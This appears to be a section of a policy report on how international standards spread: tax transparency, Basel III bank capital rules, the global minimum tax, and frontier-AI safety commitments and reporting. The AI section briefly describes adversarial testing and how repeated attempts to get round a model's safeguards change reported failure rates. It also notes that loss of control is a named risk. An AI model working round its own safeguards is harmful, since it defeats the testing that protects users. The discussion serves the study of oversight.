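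Precision was not enough either. The demand for twelve treaties was precise, but havens could meet it without giving up their business. The Common Reporting Standard specified which information havens had to send and when.

Automatic exchange also changed what tax authorities could observe. Under the earlier treaties, a German with an undeclared account in Singapore was safe unless somebody had already found it. Under the standard, the account appears in a file that German officials can compare with the person's tax return. In the inequality used earlier for bank supervision, the chance of detection rises sharply while the penalty stays the same. But detection improves more for taxpayers than for banks. If a bank in Singapore leaves an account out of its report, officials in Berlin may never know, so the system still relies on Singapore to inspect its banks. Members of the OECD's Global Forum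 on tax transparency review one another to check that these inspections happen.

The Common Reporting Standard depends on the FATF's work in a similar way. In 2005, under an agreement with the EU, Switzerland began to tax interest paid to EU residents, but the tax did not apply to companies. Niels Johannesen found that Swiss deposits held directly by EU residents fell by 30 to 40 per cent within months, relative to other foreign deposits, as many owners put shell companies between themselves and their accounts. The Common Reporting Standard tries to close this gap by making banks look behind such companies. A bank that does not know the real owner will report the wrong person or nobody, so the standard uses the FATF's rules to decide who controls a company.

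FATCA best explains why governments accepted the standard when they did. Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland had resisted automatic exchange with their European neighbours for more than a decade, but gave way within a few years of the American law. Once a Swiss bank had built systems to report its American customers, reporting its German ones cost much less, and the Swiss government could no longer say that secrecy was a principle. But FATCA applies only to Americans, so it cannot have directly caused Germans or Brazilians to withdraw their deposits. Those withdrawals must have resulted from the wider standard or from other events in the same years, such as leaks of bank records, prosecutions of Swiss banks and amnesties for people who declared their accounts.

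Most plausibly, American law forced havens to concede, and automatic reporting made the concession effective. Havens might have ignored the OECD's reporting standard without FATCA. If the standard had been weaker, governments might have signed another round of treaties like those of 2009, even with FATCA. In Brazil, American tax credits similarly gave the government a reason to adopt detailed OECD transfer pricing rules that it had long rejected.

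The United States applied the decisive pressure for automatic exchange of account data, but has been able to stay out of the resulting system. Since 2017 the EU has kept its own list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, which it uses partly to penalise places that do not exchange this data automatically. It has listed American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but not the United States.

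## Can convergence survive without the strongest state? Bank capital and the minimum tax

Automatic exchange of account data spread without the United States as a member, but only after an American law had forced tax havens to yield. Bank capital and the taxation of multinationals are harder tests. In both, the United States helped write the international rules, then held back from adopting them while other countries were still putting them into law. The other countries should then have begun to abandon the rules if the pressure view is right, and continued adopting them if the coordination or learning view is.

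### What Basel III asks of banks

The Basel Committee began agreeing the Basel III standards in 2010, in response to the financial crisis. Under the 1988 accord, only a small part of a bank's required capital had to be shareholders' equity, which absorbs losses most reliably. The Basel III standard for equity is in effect 7 per cent of risk-adjusted assets, made up of a 4.5 per cent minimum and a 2.5 per cent buffer.

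Large banks can shrink this requirement by using their own models to estimate how risky their assets are. The Committee's final reforms, which it completed between 2017 and 2019, limit the saving with an "output floor". If M is a bank's risk-adjusted assets according to its models and S is the figure from the regulators' standard formula, the bank has to use

A = max(M, 0.725 × S).

Suppose the standard formula puts a bank's risk-adjusted assets at €1,000 million and the bank's own models put them at €500 million. Without the floor, the bank needs €35 million of equity. The floor raises its risk-adjusted assets to €725 million and the equity it needs to about €51 million.

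The final reforms also include new rules for market risk, the risk of losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank trades. Members agreed to apply the package from January 2023 and to phase in some parts over five years.

### The EU's failing grade

In the Basel Committee's 2014 peer reviews, reviewers graded 14 components of each jurisdiction's capital rules as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and then gave an overall grade. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) explains that the reviews do not assess how supervisors behave or whether banks hold enough capital. They therefore cover the second step of adoption but not the third.

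Eight of the EU's components were compliant and four largely compliant. The rules on banks' own credit models were materially non-compliant, mainly in their treatment of loans to small businesses, companies and governments. The rules on losses from a trading partner's worsening credit were non-compliant because the EU exempted certain derivatives from the capital charge. The EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant". The United States received "largely compliant" the same day, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee*. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that no other jurisdiction reviewed by then had failed.

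According to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*, an earlier review of the EU's draft rules had also found two serious problems: too little capital against risky assets such as low-rated government debt, and capital of doubtful quality. The quality of capital was not among the failing components in 2014, so the EU may have fixed it in response to the first review. But EU legislators were still negotiating the text and could have fixed it anyway.

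In its reply to the 2014 grade, *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission welcomed the reviews but stressed that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. The EU then reported on its own follow-up every year from 2016 to 2019. But the banking law it passed in 2024 kept both the derivatives exemption and the lower capital requirements for loans to small businesses.

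Peer review worked better elsewhere. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that national authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws that reviewers found in their rules. The Committee also noted that many members amended their regulations because of the reviews. Since the Committee cannot penalize members, this is reasonable evidence that they learned from the reviews, or at least cared about their reputations. It also suggests that members correct the flaws that are easy for them to fix. The EU defended the exemptions that its companies and banks valued, even while the United States still supported the standards.

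### How far the final reforms had spread by late 2026

According to the Basel Committee, the output floor and the new credit rules were in force in about 80 per cent of 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, and the market risk rules in nearly 40 per cent. More than 40 per cent of members had brought the final standards into effect in the previous twelve months. Most of that year's increase came from eight EU countries that all apply one EU regulation, so it is weaker evidence than it appears for the coordination view, which predicts that adoption speeds up as others join. Counting the EU once would lower the share with an output floor from about 80 to a little over 70 per cent.

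*Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third of jurisdictions had every revised standard fully in place, and that Turkey and India had none. Even a standard that is in force may not yet apply in full. The EU's floor started at 50 per cent in 2025 and will not reach 72.5 per cent until 2030.

| | Credit rules and output floor | Market risk rules |
|---|---|---|
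| Japan | In force | In force |
| Canada | In force, but regulators stopped raising the floor at 67.5 per cent | In force |
| EU | In force since January 2025, with the floor rising until 2030 | Due January 2027, after two delays and with three years of relief |
| United Kingdom | Due January 2027 | Standard formula due 2027, banks' own models 2028 |
| United States | Proposed, final vote expected December 2026 | Proposed without an output floor |

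American regulators first proposed their version in July 2023. According to Banking Dive, it would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19 per cent, and a later plan by 9 per cent. Banks fought both, and neither took effect. In March 2026 the regulators issued a new proposal, which they expected to reduce required capital modestly. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the main rules would now apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $100 billion. Together with other recent rules and proposals, the package would cut required Tier 1 capital, the kind that best absorbs losses, by 5.6 to 7.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*.

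The proposal also leaves out the output floor, which American regulators had fought to include in the international agreement (*US blows the floors off Basel III* calls the floor abandoned). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards. Her predecessor, Michael Barr, cast the board's only vote against the proposal. In his dissent (Federal Reserve, 2026), he objected that the market risk rules fell well short of the international standard. He counted more than 20 significant weakenings in all and feared a "race to the bottom". On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

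The United States proposed to adopt the new market risk rules in weaker form, though foreign regulators had privately feared that it would drop them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on New Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). Calls for the EU to weaken its rules too followed at once.

### Europe's response

The EU had planned to apply the market risk rules in January 2025. It postponed them by a year in July 2024 and by another year in June 2025, which used up the delay its law allowed. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief instead, to start in January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected.

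The main form of relief is a multiplier for banks whose requirement would otherwise rise. If the new rules increased a bank's capital requirement for trading from €100 million to €130 million, it could multiply the new figure by 100/130, or about 0.77, and stay at €100 million. A bank whose requirement falls can keep the lower figure. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years awaiting US standards* described the measure as another delay, and a bank that uses the multiplier needs much the same capital as it would under a delay.

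In the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the European Commission names the United States as the most important reason for the first delay and cites American departures from the standard to justify the relief. Britain's regulator gave a similar reason in January 2025, when it delayed its own rules until 2027.

A government that wanted to please its banks would give the same explanation, and the EU's record on the 2014 findings shows that it can weaken Basel rules without an American example. The EU's choice of which rules to delay is more informative. French banks compete with American banks in derivatives trading worldwide but rarely for mortgages in Lyon, so pressure from a large foreign market should affect the rules on trading first. It did: the EU applied the credit rules in January 2025, when the United States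 had adopted neither set, and delayed only the market risk rules, which cover trading.

Two other differences could have produced the same contrast. The market risk rules were already late before the United States became an obstacle, because the Committee agreed them in 2016, rewrote them by 2019 and postponed them during the pandemic. EU law also let the Commission delay or adjust the market risk rules by itself if other countries fell behind, whereas changing the output floor requires new legislation. Japan and Canada don't fit the pressure explanation well. Both have banks that compete with American ones, yet they had applied the market risk rules by June 2024, when the United States had set no date.

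The EU is now reconsidering the output floor too. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission communication on competitiveness in single banking market* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission confirmed its commitment to Basel standards but announced a review of several rules, including the floor. The Commission again argued that the EU applies the standards to every bank, of which it now has more than 4,500, according to Freshfields. Joshua Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) found that banks would gain most by 2033 if the EU made its temporary relief from the floor permanent.

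### How the minimum tax works

The global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, came out of the Inclusive Framework, the OECD-led forum on tax avoidance. More than 135 countries and territories agreed to it in 2021. It taxes multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million at a rate of at least 15 per cent in each country where they operate. The OECD published model rules that no country has to adopt. Members agreed only that any country introducing the tax would follow the model rules, and that the others would accept its doing so.

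If a group pays less than 15 per cent in some country, the model gives three sets of governments a turn at collecting the difference:

1. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can charge the parent.
3. If neither does, a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule lets other adopting countries where the group operates share the amount. Half the split depends on where the group's employees are and half on where its buildings and equipment are.

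Suppose a group with its parent in country H earns 100 in country Z, which taxes it at 5 per cent. The shortfall is 10. The group also operates in countries A and B. Of its employees in those two countries, A has 75 per cent, and each has half the equipment. Under the backstop, A's share is ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625, so it collects 6.25 and B collects 3.75. (The real rules first exempt some profit linked to payroll and equipment.)

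| Countries that have adopted the rules | Z collects | H collects | A collects | B collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| H, A and B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, with H's companies exempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, A and B, with H's companies exempt | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once A and B have adopted the rules, Z cannot keep the group's tax low by staying out. Staying out only gives 10 to other treasuries. The backstop turns a contest to offer the lowest rate into something close to a coordination problem, in which each new adopter gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

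By the end of 2025, more than 50 jurisdictions had put at least one of these taxes into law, including most EU members, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Many of them already taxed companies at well over 15 per cent, so their adoption is weak evidence that the international rules influenced them. Bermuda and Bahrain are better evidence. Neither had a general tax on company profits, and both introduced a 15 per cent tax on large multinationals from 2025. They probably would not have done so in the same year and at that rate without the international rules.

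### The American exemption

The Biden administration had backed the agreement, but Congress never passed the model rules. In January 2025 President Trump repudiated the agreement, claiming that it gave other governments power over American income. The backstop was supposed to make refusal expensive by letting adopters tax American groups on profits that the United States taxed lightly, so that H, in the example, would gain nothing for its companies by staying out.

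The United States threatened retaliation instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the backstop. On 28 June the G7 announced an understanding that would exempt American-owned groups from both the parent-country tax and the backstop, on their domestic and foreign profits. Congress dropped the retaliatory tax from the bill.

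The Inclusive Framework adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. It rests on the idea that the United States already has minimum taxes. The American tax on foreign profits, however, pools income from different countries. A group that earns 100 taxed at 5 per cent in one country and 100 taxed at 25 per cent in another pays 15 per cent on average, so it would owe nothing more under a pooled 15 per cent minimum. The OECD's rules apply the minimum to each country separately, so the group would owe another 10 on the profits taxed at 5 per cent.

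The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes, so country Z can still collect 10 from an American group, as the last row of the table shows. But if Z doesn't collect it, no other country can, so Z again has some reason to use low taxes to attract American companies. Its incentives for European and Japanese groups have not changed, because their home governments will still collect any top-up tax that Z doesn't.

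The exemption did not lead most other countries to abandon the tax. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* reported in September 2026 that several countries had moved forward with the rules since the American withdrawal. Indonesia, for example, issued procedures for registration, filing and enforcement (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026, *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*). *Unpicking Pillar Two* also quotes the campaigner Zorka Milin, who thinks the arrangement "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Groups that use the calendar year had until the end of June 2026 to file their first returns, for 2024, so it is too early to say how well tax authorities enforce the rules.

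### Why some parts held

The pressure view correctly predicts where the rules gave way, but it predicts a wider collapse than has occurred.

| | Since the United States held back | Who bears the cost of keeping it | What it takes to undo it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rules and output floor | Mostly kept, though the floor is under review | Banks and borrowers, mainly at home | New legislation |
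| Market risk rules | Delayed and softened in the EU | Banks that compete with American ones | A Commission decision, within limits |
| Domestic top-up taxes | Kept, with more countries preparing to collect | Multinationals that used low-tax countries | Unanimous agreement to change the directive |
| Tax on American groups' profits in other countries | Given up | Investors and exporters exposed to retaliation | Already conceded |

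Coordination best explains why the top-up taxes survived. A low-tax country that repealed its own would lose revenue to the home countries of European and Asian multinationals, whatever the United States did. The output floor has no such mechanism. A country that drops it keeps any benefit to its banks, and no other government imposes the missing capital requirement. Copying a known standard may still reassure lenders to a country's banks, as Simmons argued about the 1988 accord, but that did not stop the EU from keeping exemptions that reviewers had found non-compliant.

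Law also slowed any retreat in the EU, where countries adopted the minimum tax through a directive that they can change only if all 27 agree. Guidance that began as voluntary had become hard to abandon, so continued compliance doesn't prove that EU governments still want the rules. The learning view has less support, because few governments have kept a rule that put them at a real disadvantage after the United States declined it. In March 2026 the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee repeated that they expected full implementation, according to the committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026), but the Commission adopted its relief three months later.

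The Commission plans to propose its banking legislation in the first quarter of 2027, according to John Berrigan (2026), its director-general for financial services. If the EU then makes the relief from the output floor permanent, the floor will have lasted mainly because it was slow to change. If the EU instead lets the relief expire on schedule, despite weaker American rules, that would be much better evidence that its governments value the standard. The Basel Committee does not expect to publish its next review of the EU until 2027, or of the United States until 2029, so any failing grade may come after both have settled their rules.

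## International guidance on frontier AI and how developers have followed it

No international body grades frontier AI developers the way the Basel Committee's reviewers grade its members' banking rules, so outsiders depend mostly on what developers write about themselves. Governments have issued guidance for these companies increasingly often since 2023, and developers have published enough in response for researchers to count the documents and score their contents.

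### What the main texts call for

| Text | Who should act | What they should do | How precise it is | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019, updated 2024 | Governments and everyone who develops or uses AI | Make AI safe, transparent and accountable | Aims only | The OECD tracks countries' progress |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct, 2023 | Developers of advanced AI | Take 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly | Names the actions, leaves the methods open | Companies report on themselves |
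| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The 20 companies that signed | Publish a safety framework | Fixed deadline, contents largely open | No official body, though researchers compare the results |
| OECD due diligence guidance, 2026 | Companies that develop or use AI | Find and manage the risks of their work with AI | A process, with no limits on results | Possibly the national offices that hear complaints about multinationals |
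| G7 chair's statement, October 2026 | G7 governments | Coordinate how they share information on risks and incidents | Options for discussion | Nobody |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Governments, companies and research groups that sign | Build a common evaluation framework and publish findings in a standard format | Framework and format still to be written | National authorities and independent evaluators |

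The OECD's principles reach the most people and are the least specific. The OECD's index of progress covers countries, so readers can learn little from it about any one developer.

The G7's code is for companies and other organisations. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where leaders launched a process on generative AI. Ministers adopted the code that December and agreed in March 2024 to monitor how companies applied it. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions on subjects such as testing, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies answer voluntarily and in their own words, and the OECD publishes their answers.

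Under the Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks. METR is a research organisation that helped develop the idea of such frameworks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds for severe risk and explain what it would do if a model reached one, including halting the model's development or release if its safeguards were inadequate. The companies could choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards themselves.

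The OECD released its due diligence guidance at a summit in India in early 2026. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, a page from AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for multinational companies, describes the guidance as a risk management framework that fits different countries' laws. The OECD also planned an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance. A company that operates in ten countries would benefit from such a tool even if nobody checked its compliance, as the coordination view predicts.

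### Two texts from the autumn of 2026

On 20 October 2026, the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier AI. The French chair then issued a statement, which *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They named loss of control as a danger, along with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, but listed a dedicated high-level group only as an option.

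The ministers preferred to use existing bodies, including the Hiroshima reporting framework and a network of government institutes that measure and evaluate advanced AI. This avoids a long argument over the design of a new organisation, but it also leaves the work divided among four separate G7 channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs.

The United States took part in that meeting but was not among the first signatories of the Paris declaration three weeks later. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only two of the seven G7 countries are on the list, and China is not. Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and campaign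 groups also signed. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. Five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments signed in Paris, though the declaration remains open to others.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also accept independent evaluation. Their easiest promise to check is that they will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository. Each signatory will presumably judge what is sensitive, so it could withhold its worst results.

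A standard format matters because small differences in method can change a result a great deal. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards. One company tries each harmful request once and reports a failure rate of 2 per cent. Another company tries each request ten times and counts a failure if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it reports

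1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent, for a model that is exactly as safe. Customers and regulators who saw only the headline figures would prefer the company that had tested less. A format that fixed the number of attempts would remove this advantage, and any outsider could see whether a signatory had used it.

### Who reported under the Hiroshima framework

Organisations submitted 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. They submitted four more in November. Many of the organisations that first reported in 2026 do not build frontier models. The OECD's list for that year includes the Paris transport operator RATP, a legal research company and, for the second year, a preparatory school in South Korea.

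Participation did not increase among the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Five of them reported in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Google among the participants. At most five reported in 2026. Cohere joined, but Amazon had not filed a new report by late November.

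The G7 presidency seems to have influenced which organisations took part. No French organisation reported in 2025, when Canada held the presidency. In May 2026, when France held it, the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in Paris alongside a meeting of G7 ministers, and nine of the 31 reports that followed were French. The French government may have encouraged French organisations to take part, but their participation doesn't show that they manage risk any differently.

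Pledges did not reliably predict who would report. At the Paris launch, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version of the framework. By the end of November, about 21 of 56 had done so. Amazon and Mistral had pledged but were not on the list of reports, while Anthropic reported without having pledged. Some organisations may simply be late, since the OECD first encouraged them to report by 1 September but will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. In the first round, too, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted a report.

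Government endorsement has spread more easily. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the group that supports the Hiroshima process. By August 2026, the group had grown to 69 countries and the EU. But joining requires almost nothing of a government. When Bogen and colleagues wrote, companies in 13 of the member countries could not submit a report because their governments had not joined the OECD bodies or agreements that determine eligibility.

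### What the reports disclose

In 2025, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analysed the first 20 reports. Many organisations said they used adversarial testing, in which staff or outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Developers of highly capable models described thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations said they told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical methods such as watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content.

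Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide policies, one covered particular models, and ten did both, so readers could rarely compare them directly. Most did not distinguish practices already in use from plans and pilots. The reports described tests but seldom gave results, such as error rates.

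The questions caused part of this vagueness, because many were about whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer yes with a general description. But the developers of the most capable models also seemed to choose vagueness. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies under intense scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and linked to their own policy documents instead. Companies can edit those documents later, so the links are also a weak record of what a company did at the time.

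The second version combines tick boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* counts practices for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of those said they had specific ways to identify the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. This gap matters because the same model is more dangerous when it has access to, for example, a company's bank account.

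The figures still rest on what organisations say about themselves. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report, but without inspections it would have to learn of the problem from someone else.

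Changes in which organisations report could also distort comparisons between years. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by late November 2026, although participants are supposed to report every 12 months. If ten of the original 25 had used outside testers, and the nine that did not report again were all among the other 15, the share using outside testers would rise from 40 per cent to 62.5 per cent (10 of 16) without any organisation changing its practice.

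### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments produced a clearer response from frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when the summit met. Only four companies had one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), but 12 did by December 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati AI company G42 published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

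The timing is good evidence that the commitments made a difference. Companies that were going to publish frameworks anyway would have had little reason to do so in the same month, and no law yet required them to. The commitments cannot have caused the three companies that acted before Seoul to adopt their frameworks, although they may have made those frameworks harder to drop.

Eight companies did not fully meet their commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. xAI first released a draft, then published its final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The companies without frameworks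 faced no formal penalty because the commitments provided for none.

A company may have a plan without publishing it. Under the EU's code of practice, for example, signatories send their frameworks to a regulator. But the Seoul commitments were meant to let outsiders read the plans, and nobody outside Mistral or Zhipu could read one from either company.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the 12 frameworks by checking for nine common elements. All 12 described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The more demanding commitments were less common. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities.

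Counting elements gives a vague sentence the same credit as a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent, for a framework that did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent. A company that said it "may" do something scored lower than one that said it would. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

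The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these areas, and its average of 34 per cent was the highest total. The median total was 18 per cent. The table shows the totals alongside the companies' participation in the other two schemes and adds Mistral for comparison.

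| Company | Framework score | Hiroshima report in 2025 or 2026 | Among the first to sign the Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | No | No |
| Meta | 21% | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes, as Google | No |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes, in 2025 | No |
| xAI | 16% | No | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No |
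| Magic | 11% | No | No |
| Naver | 10% | No | No |
| Cohere | 8% | Yes, in 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No framework by December 2025 | No | Yes |

Companies that signed more texts do not reliably have stronger frameworks. Cohere took part in all three schemes and has the lowest score, while Meta took part in only one and scores more than twice as high. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the nine that came later. The commitments therefore seem to have led more companies to publish frameworks, but mostly weaker ones, although the earlier companies had also had more time to revise theirs.

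Stelling and colleagues then asked how well a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. If company i scores sᵢₖ on criterion k, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion, its total is roughly Sᵢ = Σ wₖsᵢₖ. The best score available from existing practice, which they call the peer ceiling, is

C = Σ wₖ × maxᵢ(sᵢₖ).

A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, which public frameworks should make possible, but by late 2025 they had done little of this. The gap was widest in governance, where matching the best on every criterion would have given a score of 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. Older industries also offer plenty of governance models. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving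 internal auditors, and more than half did not mention an executive in charge of risk.

Some gaps were common to the whole industry. Almost no company committed to looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. None scored above 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Several companies also measured their risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company may drop a safeguard once a rival has released a similar model without it, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard for all.

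### How far to trust the scores

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found strengths in both. The frameworks had concrete thresholds and triggers for testing that the general standards lacked, but they often didn't explain why a threshold was chosen or how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. Several researchers on this second study belong to SaferAI, which produced the scores, so the two studies are not fully independent.

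SaferAI also helped G42 to write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. Other evaluators rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, because it also considered research and other safety work. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute compiles from 33 indicators, also placed Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, and Google DeepMind lost points for often using discretionary wording in its own.

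A score for a document can overstate or understate how careful a company is, because a company may write down much more or much less than it does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing the tests. The model's abilities in cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, since the final framework includes other measures. This is the most specific evidence of nominal adoption among the frontier developers, and a count of common elements would not show it.

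Revisions are harder to judge when a company does not explain them. Stelling and colleagues found several that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear reason. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its safety policy that they had scored, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that it had reached version 3.4 later that year. A company might revise its policy often because it is learning quickly or because it is adjusting its promises to fit its plans. Outsiders could tell which if the company published a list of changes with reasons.

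### Whether reporting teaches companies anything

Some evidence from inside companies supports the learning view. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report under the Hiroshima framework. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, many said that preparing the report had been as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on terms and decide who was responsible for what. Some companies also used the reports to compare themselves with their peers.

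These benefits are plausible and could matter in an emergency, when a company that has already decided who can stop a release will act faster. But the interviewees had all volunteered to report, and none of the published findings identifies a model that a company delayed or a safeguard it added because of the exercise. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies explain how reporting had changed their practices, which would supply the missing evidence.

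The questionnaire has improved. In the first round, companies complained that they did not know whether to describe particular models or general policies, or whether to answer as developers or users of AI. The OECD's second version separates developers from users and adds questions about agents. This revision follows at least part of the cycle that Sabel and Zeitlin describe, in which participants compare results and then revise the measures.

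Comparing companies' reports has met more resistance. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected, fearing that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward impressive writing over candor. The fear is reasonable, since a company that admits a failure would look worse than one that hides it. But without some comparison, a company with strong safeguards gains little from reporting, because customers can't tell it from a company with weak ones. Safety frameworks were scored without the companies' consent, and this produced much more useful information about how they differ.

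### Floridi's case against more declarations

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that the growing number of texts is itself a problem. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration at Bletchley in 2023. Further declarations followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, where 88 countries and organisations signed in 2026. Floridi compares issuing more declarations without more enforcement to printing money without more production. Each declaration comes to count for less, just as each banknote loses value.

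In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers stop coming because there was no wolf. Floridi thinks the dangers of AI are real, but that companies and officials have learned that nothing happens after a warning. In his account, they keep attending summits because attending takes little effort and refusing looks bad, but they change their conduct as little as possible. Meanwhile, the public assumes that somebody is in charge, and campaigners spend time drafting principles that they could have spent pressing for laws.

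Floridi does not reject all soft law. Some texts prepare the way for binding rules, as decades of voluntary guidelines did for European data protection law, and others take the place of such rules. He offers four signs of the useful kind:

1. It has an expiry date or a procedure for review.
2. It leads to a binding agreement on a stated timetable.
3. It gives particular duties to identifiable parties.
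4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

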